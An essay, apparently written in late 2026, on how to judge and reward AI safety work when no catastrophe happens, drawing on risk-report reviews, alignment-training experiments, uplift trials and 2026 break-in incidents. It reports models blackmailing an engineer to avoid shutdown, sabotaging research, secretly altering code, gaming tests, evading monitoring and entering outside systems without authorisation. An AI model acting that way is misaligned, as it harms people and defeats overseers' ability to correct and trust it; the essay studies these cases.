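Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. It claimed that its models were unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing, and very unlikely to be severely and pervasively misaligned without Anthropic knowing. If they were misaligned in this way, it considered its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Its previous report had rated the same risk "very low", according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

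METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as intended.

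An argument from limited ability holds whatever goals a model has, because a model that cannot plan and carry out a long operation in secret cannot cause this kind of catastrophe. Good behaviour is harder to establish, because a model with dangerous goals might behave well whenever it is tested.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. A reassuring result means little if a dangerous model would have produced it too. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and uses a test that 95% of safe models pass. A pass lowers that chance only to 6.6% if 60% of dangerous models also pass, but to 0.6% if only 5% of them do.

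The reviewers had similar doubts about the safeguards. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have given the monitoring too much credit.

The review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues called it "relatively lightweight" and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. Its feedback led to small changes, mostly in wording, and METR kept its conclusions. METR expects different terms in future, now that Anthropic has agreed to place evaluators inside the company.

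Anthropic had already conceded part of the criticism in its report, where it acknowledged that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believed, that these might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it thought. The two organisations therefore agree on the rating and on many of the weak points. They disagree more about how strongly the evidence on alignment and monitoring supports that rating.

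### Effective safety work may explain little of the quiet

METR's conclusion does not imply that the safety work is useless. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a current model could cause a catastrophe. If it could, there is a 10% chance that it would try without alignment training and a 2% chance with it. Monitoring stops half of all attempts. Now suppose a later model has an 80% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, and everything else stays the same:

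| | Current model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it could cause a catastrophe | 1% | 80% |
| Risk without the safety work | 0.1% | 8% |
| Risk with the safety work | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Risk reduction | 0.09 points | 7.2 points |

The safety work reduces the risk by 90% with both models, but it deserves 80 times as much credit with the later one. With the current model, the probability of a year with no catastrophe is 99.9% without the work and 99.99% with it, so such a year is almost no evidence of whether the work is effective.

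The calculation assumes that the training and monitoring will work as well on the later model, but a more capable model might be better at getting around the monitoring. If earlier models caused no catastrophe because their abilities were limited, a developer that credits its safeguards may still be relying on them when models become capable of causing one.

### How long limited ability will last

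The evidence for limited ability is becoming weaker. In June 2026, METR tested Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in Anthropic's report, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. It still misread subtle instructions at times, and it chose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but the tasks were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on its abilities.

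A test that a model nearly passes in full gives only a lower bound on the model's ability. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote that the skills models need for AI research are also getting harder to measure. These skills matter especially here because a model that can do such research could help build more capable successors sooner.

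METR also examined that risk more closely, this time with extensive private data from Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support a rating of "very low" for the same kind of risk.

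Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, thinks forecasts are even less reliable. She wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to set a confident upper limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because AI might suddenly speed up its own development. If she is right, METR's favourable verdict on July's models is weak evidence about the following year's models.

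### Running a model with and without safety training

Evaluators of AI can copy a model, give one copy extra safety training, and put both through the same test. The copy without the training shows directly what would have happened without it, at least in that test. No such comparison was possible for the Y2K software repairs or the efforts to protect the ozone layer.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used this method at Anthropic to study a failure that researchers had found in models from several companies. In simulated workplaces, models sometimes did seriously unethical things to achieve a goal or avoid being shut down. In one scenario, a model reads emails revealing that an engineer is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair.

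Most of the experiments used older models, chiefly Claude Sonnet 4. It had finished its initial training before Anthropic published the scenarios, so it could not have read about them. The team gave copies of it different sets of example conversations, then measured how often each copy misbehaved in three scenarios, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The amount of training is in tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

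| Extra training | Tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI does the right thing in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, but it explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| More conversations of this kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises people who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training the model on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour had surprisingly little effect. To get examples with better reasoning, the researchers told the AI writing them to think carefully about ethics and respect the rules, then deleted those instructions before training. The new examples worked far better, although the AI did the right thing in both sets.

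The advice conversations worked just as well with a twenty-eighth of the text, even though the person in them faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. Kutasov and colleagues also tested leaving out the last step in producing these conversations, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, almost as high as with no extra training.

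By the measure used for the other cases, the best new training gets 21 percentage points of credit on this test. This is only what it adds to the original Claude Sonnet 4, which already had ordinary safety training. As in the case of the fielder and the wall, this would be the wrong figure for deciding whether to drop the older training.

### Training that only fixes the test

The last two rows of the table look equally good on the misbehaviour test, but Kutasov and colleagues also used a separate automated audit that puts models through a wider range of situations. The advice conversations produced the best overall result in that audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit. The researchers consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

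This happened with released models too. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas resembling the test, and the model then hardly ever resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which the company trained with the broader methods.

Those methods also included documents about Claude's constitution and stories in which AIs behave well. In one experiment, a large set of these cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results, could have undone this improvement, but in smaller models the improvement lasted.

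In December 2026, however, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He said that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who had seen the same problem with the most direct kind of training. They did find some methods that carry over better, mostly by testing older models in simulations, but one successful transfer to another test does not refute Lindsey's general judgement about the results of alignment training.

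Newer failures support his view. In July 2026 Lynch, Hughes and colleagues described frontier models that secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. These were also simulations, but the situations differed from those developers had worked on since the blackmail results.

### From misbehaviour in a test to disasters in the world

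Even training that carries over to every simulation may not prevent a proportionate share of disasters. Suppose a model gets 10,000 chances a year to do something seriously wrong. It takes 22% of them (2,200) without the extra training and 1% (100) with it. If each act has one chance in 100,000 of causing a disaster, the training cuts the annual risk from about 2.2% to 0.1%.

If more capable models raised the chance to one in 100 per act, a disaster would be almost certain without the training, and the risk would still be 63% with it. The training has the same effect on behaviour as in the previous case, but there it prevents nearly all of the disasters. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that models are not yet capable enough for a tendency to blackmail to be catastrophic, and that their audits cannot rule out situations in which a model would choose to do catastrophic harm.

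The 22% and 1% are rates in situations that researchers designed to tempt a model, so the rates in ordinary use are probably much lower. On the other hand, developers run millions of copies of the same model, all with the same flaws, so the acts are less independent than the calculation assumes.

A model may also behave better in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Cotra writes that companies report results on various alignment tests, but that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught their models to game the tests. Comparing a model with and without the training does not solve this problem. If the training taught the model to spot tests, the comparison would show a large improvement that disappears in real use.

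### Measuring the danger of biological misuse

With biological weapons, researchers can measure part of the danger from an AI model directly. They give some people access to the model, leave others without it, and compare how well the two groups do at relevant tasks. The difference, often called uplift, is the danger the model adds before any safeguards reduce it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes what is probably the largest such trial in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use AI models or one that had only the internet. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

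This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn many novices into competent virologists. Laboratory work also requires hands-on skill, which the participants lacked, and that requirement is another form of protection. But with so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The 95% range for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, and an improvement of 6 points would have nearly doubled the success rate. The group with AI also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the others. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

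The result does not carry over easily to later models, since those of late 2026 are far more capable. It also does not carry over to skilled users. A trained biologist already has the hands-on skill that most of the novices lacked, and a trial with novices can't show whether a model would give her knowledge she still needs or only tell her what she already knows.

Trials of planning have given more worrying results. In 2025 Anthropic reported that people with access to Claude Opus 4 wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons that scored about two and a half times as high as those of people who had only the internet. In an October 2026 statement reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz 2026), Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended its strict biological safeguards by citing concerning results from uplift trials and possible attempts at misuse that the company had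 blocked. The blocked attempts suggest that some people want this kind of help, but they don't show that those people could have built a weapon with it.

Anthropic introduced its stricter safeguards in May 2025, before the laboratory trial began, because it could not rule out that its newest model needed them. Judging by the trial, blocking novices at that time may have prevented very little. That would not make the decision wrong, just as the disappearance of swine flu did not make it wrong to order the vaccine. But the possibility gives developers a reason to keep measuring the danger and to tighten or relax the safeguards as the results change.

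Anthropic also ran something like a withdrawal test by accident. According to ai.rud.is, the company disclosed in August 2026 an eleven-month gap in one of the classifiers that screen conversations for signs of chemical or biological weapons work. No known attack followed, but this is weak evidence that the classifier was unnecessary. Would-be attackers did not know about the gap, so the classifier could still deter them, and the models were still trained to refuse such requests. The gap is better evidence about the company's checks, which took nearly a year to find it.

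### The break-ins of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 came closer to real-world harm. In July an AI agent that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic found four cases in which Claude models had entered outside computer systems without permission. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a similar incident, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies. These incidents were near misses for catastrophe at most.

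The four cases in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) all occurred in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the tests were misconfigured and the models were connected to the real internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal what they had done.

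Anthropic first told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as a sign of misaligned goals. Mowshowitz recounts that it later retreated from that position. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems: its models were prone to motivated reasoning and willing to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task.

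Both descriptions are partly right. Isolating the tests properly would have prevented all four incidents, because the models could not have reached anyone's systems. More careful models would also have prevented them, because they would have done no harm with the connection. It therefore makes no sense to ask what percentage of the blame belongs to poor isolation and what percentage to the models. Better isolation would not be enough on its own, though. In a separate incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported, the testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it still took actions that nobody had authorised.

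The incidents make it much harder to say that there is no danger. Models broke into real systems without anyone asking them to attack a real target. But they were carrying out a test exercise, not pursuing a secret plan against their developers, so the break-ins are better evidence that models can be reckless than that they are plotting.

The incidents cannot show whether the safeguards on released models work, because the models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard in tests of this kind. The isolation of the tests failed, however, and monitoring was slow. The earliest of the four cases happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, after its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it.

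The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, using a first scan to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review more closely. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious, which is somewhat reassuring. But if Claude tends to overlook the same kinds of misconduct it tends to commit, the review shares a weakness with the models it is checking, much as Davis-Besse's two emergency cooling systems depended on a single sump.

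A nuclear engineer would now estimate how likely each incident was to become a disaster. Anthropic's first search found three break-ins in 141,000 transcripts, a rough rate of about one in 47,000 under those test conditions. To turn that rate into a risk of catastrophe, researchers would need the probability of each later step, such as a model gaining control of something important and people failing to stop it. They have almost no data on those steps.

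The companies at least treated the incidents as warnings. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development of new models while it overhauled its research and training systems. Cotra writes that Anthropic also slowed some training.

### GPT-2 and the staged release

The argument about whether AI safety precautions are needless goes back at least to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs, often convincingly. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate spam and abuse, so it published only a small version. That version had about a twelfth of the full model's 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

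OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, it worked with outside researchers to study the risks. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, hardly more than the 6.72 for the next largest version. Another group found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time. When it released the full model, it reported that it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse.

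Many people remember the episode as a false alarm. News reports had described GPT-2 as too dangerous to release, but nothing much happened after OpenAI released it. Critics at the time complained that withholding the model made it harder for other researchers to check OpenAI's work, and suspected that the warning was partly publicity. GPT-2 now looks very weak beside models anyone can download.

Others regard the staged release as sensible practice. OpenAI had called its decision an experiment and had not claimed to know that the model was dangerous. The delay lasted only nine months and produced evidence about the risks. Each release was also a small withdrawal test. When the smaller versions caused no visible harm, OpenAI had more reason to release the next one. But convincing fake text may leave no trace, so OpenAI could have missed some misuse.

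The delay probably prevented little misuse. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, released their own copy of the full model, built with about $50,000 of computing. No wave of misuse followed that release or OpenAI's in November. Limited ability, or a lack of interest among potential misusers, therefore explains the absence of such a wave better than OpenAI's caution does.

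However, the fear was reasonable for later models. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence operations that were using its much stronger models, though none seemed to have gained a much larger audience as a result. OpenAI could close the operations' accounts because the models ran on its own computers. It could not cut off users of GPT-2 in this way after publishing the full model, because people had already downloaded copies.

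## How to reward AI safety work when nothing happens

Companies, governments and charities that pay for AI safety work will usually see a year without a catastrophe whether the work was excellent or useless. They still have to decide whom to pay, and for what. If they pay too little, people will leave for jobs with visible results. If they pay carelessly, the money will go to people who were lucky or who exaggerated the danger.

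### Why prevention earns so little thanks

In *The Prophet's Paradox*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2025) writes that "the more the prophet is believed beforehand, the less they are credited afterward". This is the preparedness paradox applied to the person who gave the warning. One critic of Tabarrok's paper on pandemics had cited the 1980s warnings about the ozone layer as an example of a predicted disaster that never happened. Tabarrok thinks the paradox also explains why politicians prepare more for responding to emergencies than for preventing them. Britain's official inquiry into COVID-19 found that the country had planned to cope with the effects of a disease, not to stop its spread.

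But a funder who rewarded every prophet whose disaster failed to arrive would pay the false ones too.

Companies neglect prevention even when the disasters are small and frequent. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) draw on more than a dozen case studies in industries from chemicals to telecommunications to describe a "capability trap". When a factory falls behind, managers press people to work harder, and workers find the time by skipping maintenance and training. Output rises at once, because neglected machines take months to break down. When they do, the factory falls further behind and managers press harder.

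Managers seldom notice the trap because the pressure appears to work. In one of Repenning and Sterman's examples, a manager needs six more hours of work a week from each person. Workers find two by taking fewer breaks and four by cutting back on training and improvements. The manager sees only the six hours, and thinks the pressure worked three times as well as it did. Firms in this trap come to depend on people who rescue failing projects, and they promote those people. The paper's title quotes an engineer at a car company, and a project leader admitted to having risen by making such rescues. An AI developer that skips safety tests to meet a release date could fall into the same trap.

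Some firms stopped neglecting prevention. The chemical company Du Pont found in 1991 that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance than the best firms in its industry, yet its plants ran less of the time than theirs. It taught staff with a game in which investing in planned maintenance raises costs at first and then lowers them. Maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that had joined the programme by the end of 1993, but rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that had not joined. BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, later used the same game, and its pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998.

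These managers could reward prevention because pump failures, unlike AI catastrophes, happen often enough to count. They could compare one year with another, and plants in the programme with plants outside it, though the plants that joined early may have been better run to begin with.

In the prologue to *The Black Swan* (2007), Nassim Taleb imagines a legislator who forces airlines to fit locked, bulletproof cockpit doors just before 11 September 2001. The hijackings never happen. Nobody puts up a statue of him, pilots complain about the doors, and voters may well throw him out for wasting money.

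The story is moving because readers know what the hijackers were planning. The people in it don't, so to them the doors look like any other expensive precaution, and most such precautions would have prevented nothing that year. On the evidence they had, voters could not have honoured this legislator without also honouring many others who deserved it less. Taleb accepts that something else might have happened instead, since terrorists can change their plans. Locked doors also create a risk. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

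### A bonus for a quiet outcome

A funder could promise a bonus if no disaster happens. By the alarmist's figures from the first section, the risk is 20% without the effort and 2% with it, so the funder pays the bonus 98% of the time after good work and 80% of the time after none. With a bonus of $1 million, a hard-working team expects $980,000 and an idle one $800,000. If the work costs more than the $180,000 difference, the team does better by doing nothing.

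The bonus has to be at least $1.67 million to make $300,000 of work worthwhile, and the funder then pays an average of $1.63 million for that work. The rarer the disaster, the more the funder overpays. The last row uses the previous section's invented figures for current AI models.

| | Risk without the work | Risk with the work | Smallest bonus that makes $300,000 of work pay |
|---|---|---|---|
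| Alarmist | 20% | 2% | $1.7 million |
| Sceptic | 2% | 0.2% | $17 million |
| Current AI model | 0.1% | 0.01% | $333 million |

Once the funder has set the bonus, nobody gains by exaggerating the danger, and effective work earns more than useless work. But it attracts the wrong people, because anyone who thinks the danger is imaginary will see the bonus as free money. It also gives a team a reason to hide near misses, or to withhold bad news until after the payment date.

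A penalty for disaster gives the same incentive far more cheaply. A team that would owe $1.67 million after a disaster also saves $300,000 on average by doing the work, and the funder pays no bonus. Liability law works roughly like this, but a company cannot pay more than it has. If a firm worth $100 billion causes a loss of $1 trillion, it can cover only a tenth, so liability gives it at most a tenth of the incentive it should have. The worst disasters might also leave no court able to enforce the penalty.

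### Payment for predicted risk reduction

Instead, a funder could pay for the credit itself, at $100,000 for each percentage point by which experts expect the work to reduce the risk. The payment then doesn't depend on luck, and rare disasters no longer require enormous bonuses. But the same work earns $1.8 million on the alarmist's estimate and $180,000 on the sceptic's. A team that privately agrees with the sceptic can submit the alarmist's figures, and nobody will be able to detect this from a year without a disaster.

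People who warn of terrorism have long had this advantage. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (Mueller and Stewart, 2011) quotes the journalist James Fallows, who observed that a politician who supports ever more protection "can never be proven wrong". The politician can credit the measures if no attack comes and call for more of them if one does. The paper also cites an analyst named Friedman, who thinks experts find it easier to write about controlling a danger than to ask how large it is.

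An AI developer can make its safeguards look more effective by exaggerating how dangerous its model would be without them and by understating how dangerous it still is with them. The funder can prevent the first by having someone else estimate the risk without the safeguards. The developer can then exaggerate only the share of that risk the safeguards remove, which is usually easier to test.

### Payment for measured steps

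Funders can avoid estimating the danger by paying for things they can count, such as faults a team finds and fixes, or safeguards that improve a model's test results. Both sides can check the count, and the team is paid promptly, whatever happens.

When a reward depends on a count, people can raise the count without lowering the risk. In 1902 the French authorities in Hanoi paid for dead rats and accepted the tails as proof. Some people cut the tails off live rats and released them to breed. A team that earns money for each dangerous answer it finds in an AI model can likewise report many versions of the same answer.

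Anthropic's experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 provide a more serious example. Training on dilemmas like those in the misbehaviour test improved the test result as much as training on advice conversations did, but only the advice conversations also improved behaviour in the broader audit. A funder paying $10,000 per percentage point of improvement on the test would have paid $210,000 for either. Funders can reduce this problem by basing payment on tests the team has never seen and replacing them often.

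Managers who punish people for faults give them a reason to hide those faults. Repenning and Sterman found engineers who called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club". Each hid the defects in his own part of the product, hoping that someone else's would be found first and give him time to catch up. A developer that wants its staff to report a model's misconduct should reward the report without blaming whoever trained the model.

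Counts also treat small faults like large ones, and AI researchers lack the data to weight them as nuclear engineers do.

### Payment for information

Some safety work helps people learn how large a danger is without directly preventing anything. This can be very valuable even if the danger turns out to be small. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 billion and the effort to prevent it costs $100 million. An alarmist who believes the effort would lower the chance of disaster by 18 percentage points values it at $180 million, so she would fund it. If a study first showed that the danger was not real, she could save the $100 million.

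If the study finds a real danger, she goes ahead as planned, so the study changes nothing. If it finds no danger, she saves $100 million. She thinks there is a 50% chance of that, so the study is worth up to $50 million to her, entirely because it might be reassuring.

The sceptic, by contrast, values the effort at only $18 million, so he would not fund it at a cost of $100 million. The study helps him only if it finds that the danger is real, which he gives a 5% chance. The effort would then be worth $360 million, a net gain of $260 million, so he should pay up to $13 million for the study.

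A funder who rewards only alarming discoveries would discourage the studies that people who warn of catastrophe need most. Funders should pay researchers the same amount whatever they find. METR concluded that AI models' limited ability explains the absence of catastrophe more than Anthropic's safeguards do. That conclusion is valuable even though it prevented nothing by itself.

Researchers can still game the scheme by studying questions whose answers everyone knows, or by using tests too weak to find a danger. Companies can also keep commissioning studies to put off expensive safeguards. The best defence is to ask Alexander's question, from the swine flu programme, before paying: which result would change the decision? A study isn't worth paying for if the funder would do the same thing whatever it found.

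### Break-even analysis

People who can't agree on the size of a risk may still agree that it is large enough to act on. Break-even analysis works out how much a programme has to achieve to be worth its cost. If it costs C and the disaster would cause a loss L, the spending is worthwhile when

risk reduction > C ÷ L

If the effort cost $1 billion and the loss were $1 trillion, it would need to reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points to be worth funding. The alarmist expects it to reduce the risk by 18 points and the sceptic by 1.8, so both should want to fund it, even if they disagree about how much credit it deserves.

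Mueller and Stewart used the method to argue against spending. By 2009 the United States was spending $75 billion a year more on domestic counter-terrorism than before the attacks of 2001. They assumed that this extra money removed 45% of the risk, with older measures and a more watchful public removing another 50%. They then calculated how many attacks a year would have to succeed without any of this protection for the extra spending to pay for itself:

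| Loss from each attack | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $100 million (a high estimate for a bomb like the one that failed in Times Square in 2010) | 1,667 a year |
| $1 billion | 167 a year |
| $5 billion (an upper estimate for the London bombings of 2005) | 33 a year |
| $200 billion (the attacks of 11 September 2001) | about one every 14 months |
| $5 trillion (a nuclear bomb in New York) | one every 30 years |

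Mueller and Stewart concluded that most of the extra spending was wasted. They concede that attacks might be rare because of the security measures. But for terrorism to pose even a 1 in 100,000 yearly risk of death, which they treat as the border of acceptable risk, it would have to kill more than 3,000 Americans a year, about 35 times as many as it did. All the plots exposed since 2001 would have killed far fewer. This argument is strong for ordinary bombings, although it doesn't count plots that security deterred people from starting. It is weaker for nuclear attacks, where preventing one in 30 years would justify all the extra spending. Mueller and Stewart answer that people who fear nuclear terrorism should spend the money specifically on preventing it.

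Break-even analysis can justify spending on a programme without showing that the programme deserves credit. The threshold depends only on the cost and the possible loss, so a useless programme has the same threshold as an excellent one. If a programme needs to achieve only 0.1 points to break even, that is no evidence that it has done so.

The method is also easy to abuse when the possible loss is enormous. If someone values the loss at $1,000 trillion, a $1 billion programme needs to reduce the risk by only 0.0001 percentage points, a change so small that almost any applicant could claim it and nobody could tell it apart from zero. Suppose a disaster has a 20% chance of happening, and 300 applicants each claim that their programme would reduce it by 0.1 points. Their claims total 30 points, but if funders add the programmes one at a time, the risk can't fall by more than 20. A programme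 that passes the test may still not be the best use of the money, since another might reduce the risk more for the same cost.

### Good decisions or good results?

People who agree on all the numbers may still disagree about what deserves a reward. Some would judge people only by whether they decided well given what they knew or could have found out. This guards against outcome bias and protects officials like David Sencer, which matters because people who expect to be punished for false alarms will also raise fewer true ones.

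The case for rewarding results is that funders can rarely see what someone knew. Any team can write a memo that makes its decision look sensible, but a large fall in pump failures is much harder to fake. Rewarding results also encourages people to find out more before they decide. Taleb (2004), in *Learning to Expect the Unexpected*, points out that rewarding results works for measurable risks such as cancer rates, but that rewarding someone for preventing a war is much harder. He adds that assessments of people's work may then favour whatever is measurable.

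Retroactive funding pays for projects after they have proved useful. Its supporters argue that people agree more easily on what was useful than on what will be. That may be true of software, but when the goal was to prevent a catastrophe and none happened, people disagree about which work was useful nearly as much as about which work will be.

Paying only for good results also encourages dangerous gambles. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of preventing a $1 billion disaster and a 15% chance of causing one. On average it does $50 million of harm, so someone who judged it in advance would reject it. But if the funder pays for successes and cannot charge for failures, the people who run the project may still profit.

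A third view is that past credit matters only as a guide to future funding. Money paid for last year's work cannot change last year's risk, so funders should fund whoever will reduce risk most from now on. Luck makes past credit a worse guide, because people who succeeded by luck are no more likely than others to succeed next time. Past credit can be a poor guide even without luck. In the invented example of current and later AI models, a funder who paid in proportion to past credit would give the safety work an eightieth of what it will soon be worth.

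People notice how funders treated those who came before them, so a funder who never pays for finished work can't credibly promise to pay for work that someone is about to start. Rewarding a retired engineer who once prevented a meltdown may therefore help recruit others to prevent future meltdowns.

### The Future of Life Award

At least one prize exists for averted disasters. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI and nuclear weapons, gives it to people who received little recognition at the time for making the present much better than it might have been. Each winner receives $50,000, paid for by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Future of Life Institute's *Future of Life Award* lists these winners:

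| Year | Winners | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Vasili Arkhipov | Averting nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis |
| 2018 | Stanislav Petrov | Averting nuclear war by overriding a Soviet early-warning system |
| 2019 | Matthew Meselson | Campaigning for the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention |
| 2020 | Viktor Zhdanov, William Foege | Helping to eradicate smallpox |
| 2021 | Joseph Farman, Susan Solomon, Stephen Andersen | Protecting the ozone layer |
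| 2022 | Jeannie Peterson, Paul Crutzen, John Birks, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Carl Sagan, Georgiy Stenchikov, Alan Robock | Developing and publicising the science of nuclear winter |
| 2023 | Nicholas Meyer, Edward Hume, Brandon Stoddard, Walter Parkes, Lawrence Lasker | Reducing the risk of nuclear war through two films |
| 2024 | James Moor, Batya Friedman, Steve Omohundro | Laying the foundations of computer ethics and AI safety |

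The evidence for these achievements varies widely. Smallpox killed people every year until vaccination stopped it, so the danger was certain and the effect of the work is clear. The case for Petrov is far less certain. Crediting the films would require tracing their influence from audiences to governments and then estimating how much it changed the risk of war.

The 2024 Future of Life Award was for work on a danger that has not passed. Future of Life Institute's *As AI Capabilities Grow Dramatically, 'Future of Life Award' Given to Pioneers* (2024) linked the award to the rapid progress of AI rather than to a disaster that did not happen.

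A prize for something people did decades earlier is hard to game, but for the same reason it can't have influenced most of the winners much. Arkhipov received it almost twenty years after he died. None of the winners was honoured for showing that a feared danger was small. The scientists who tested whether bacteria could spread a tumour virus would be good candidates for a prize that recognised such work.

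### Forecasts recorded in advance

Funders can make exaggeration riskier by asking believers and sceptics to write down their forecasts before the work starts. Ross Anderson's estimates for Y2K are useful today because he made them before anyone knew the outcome. Vague warnings are easier to forget. Mueller and Stewart searched the US Department of Homeland Security's reports and found that they described the likelihood of an attack only in words such as "high" and "imminent". In 2004 Attorney General John Ashcroft was more specific, announcing that al-Qaeda had made 90% of its arrangements for an attack in the next few months. The attack did not come, and he left the episode out of his memoir.

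The alarmist and the sceptic should forecast earlier signs on which they disagree, rather than the disaster itself, because both expect the year to pass without one. Suppose the alarmist gives a 60% chance that an AI model will break out of a test environment within a year, and the sceptic gives 10%. If it happens, the odds that the alarmist is right rise sixfold. If it doesn't, the odds shift towards the sceptic by a factor of a little more than two. Either result is much stronger evidence about who is right than a year without a catastrophe.

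Paying people for accurate forecasts of rare disasters does little to keep them honest. A common method penalises forecasters in proportion to the square of their error. Suppose the true risk of disaster after a team's safety work is 0.2%, the team reports 2%, and the largest possible penalty is $1 million. The exaggeration costs the team $324 on average. If the same inflated view of the danger raises the team's claimed risk reduction from 1.8 to 18 percentage points, the team gains $1.62 million at a reward of $100,000 per point.

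Normally, nobody can check a forecast of what would have happened without the safety work. AI is a partial exception, because both sides of a dispute over the work's value can predict how a copy of the model without the new safety training will behave, and evaluators can check those predictions within days. This tests predictions about the model's behaviour, but not about whether a catastrophe would have happened.

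### Holding back part of the payment

A funder can also wait to pay until researchers have established whether the danger was real. Suppose it offers $100,000 per point of risk reduction. If the danger was real, the effort reduced the risk by 36 points and the team receives $3.6 million. Otherwise it receives nothing. A team that thinks the danger has a 50% chance of being real expects $1.8 million. A team that privately thinks the chance is 5% expects $180,000, whatever it tells the funder, so it has much less to gain by exaggerating.

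Waiting also protects work that looks bad at first. Maintenance costs at BP's Lima refinery rose by 30% in the first six months of its programme. A manager who had judged the programme then would have cancelled it, but the refinery later valued it at $43 million a year, against a yearly cost of $320,000.

But staff have to pay their rent in the meantime, so the funder should cover the cost of the work immediately and hold back only a bonus. The arrangement also gives no bonus to people who sensibly prepared for a danger that turned out not to exist. For some dangers, such as nuclear war, good evidence may never arrive. A team that earns millions if the danger is real should not investigate whether it is.

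### Evaluators inside AI companies

Whichever scheme a funder chooses, someone has to check the developer's claims. Outside evaluators used to test mainly the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model may already have done harm during internal use. The risk also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo, which does this kind of evaluation itself, says tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the break-in at Hugging Face.

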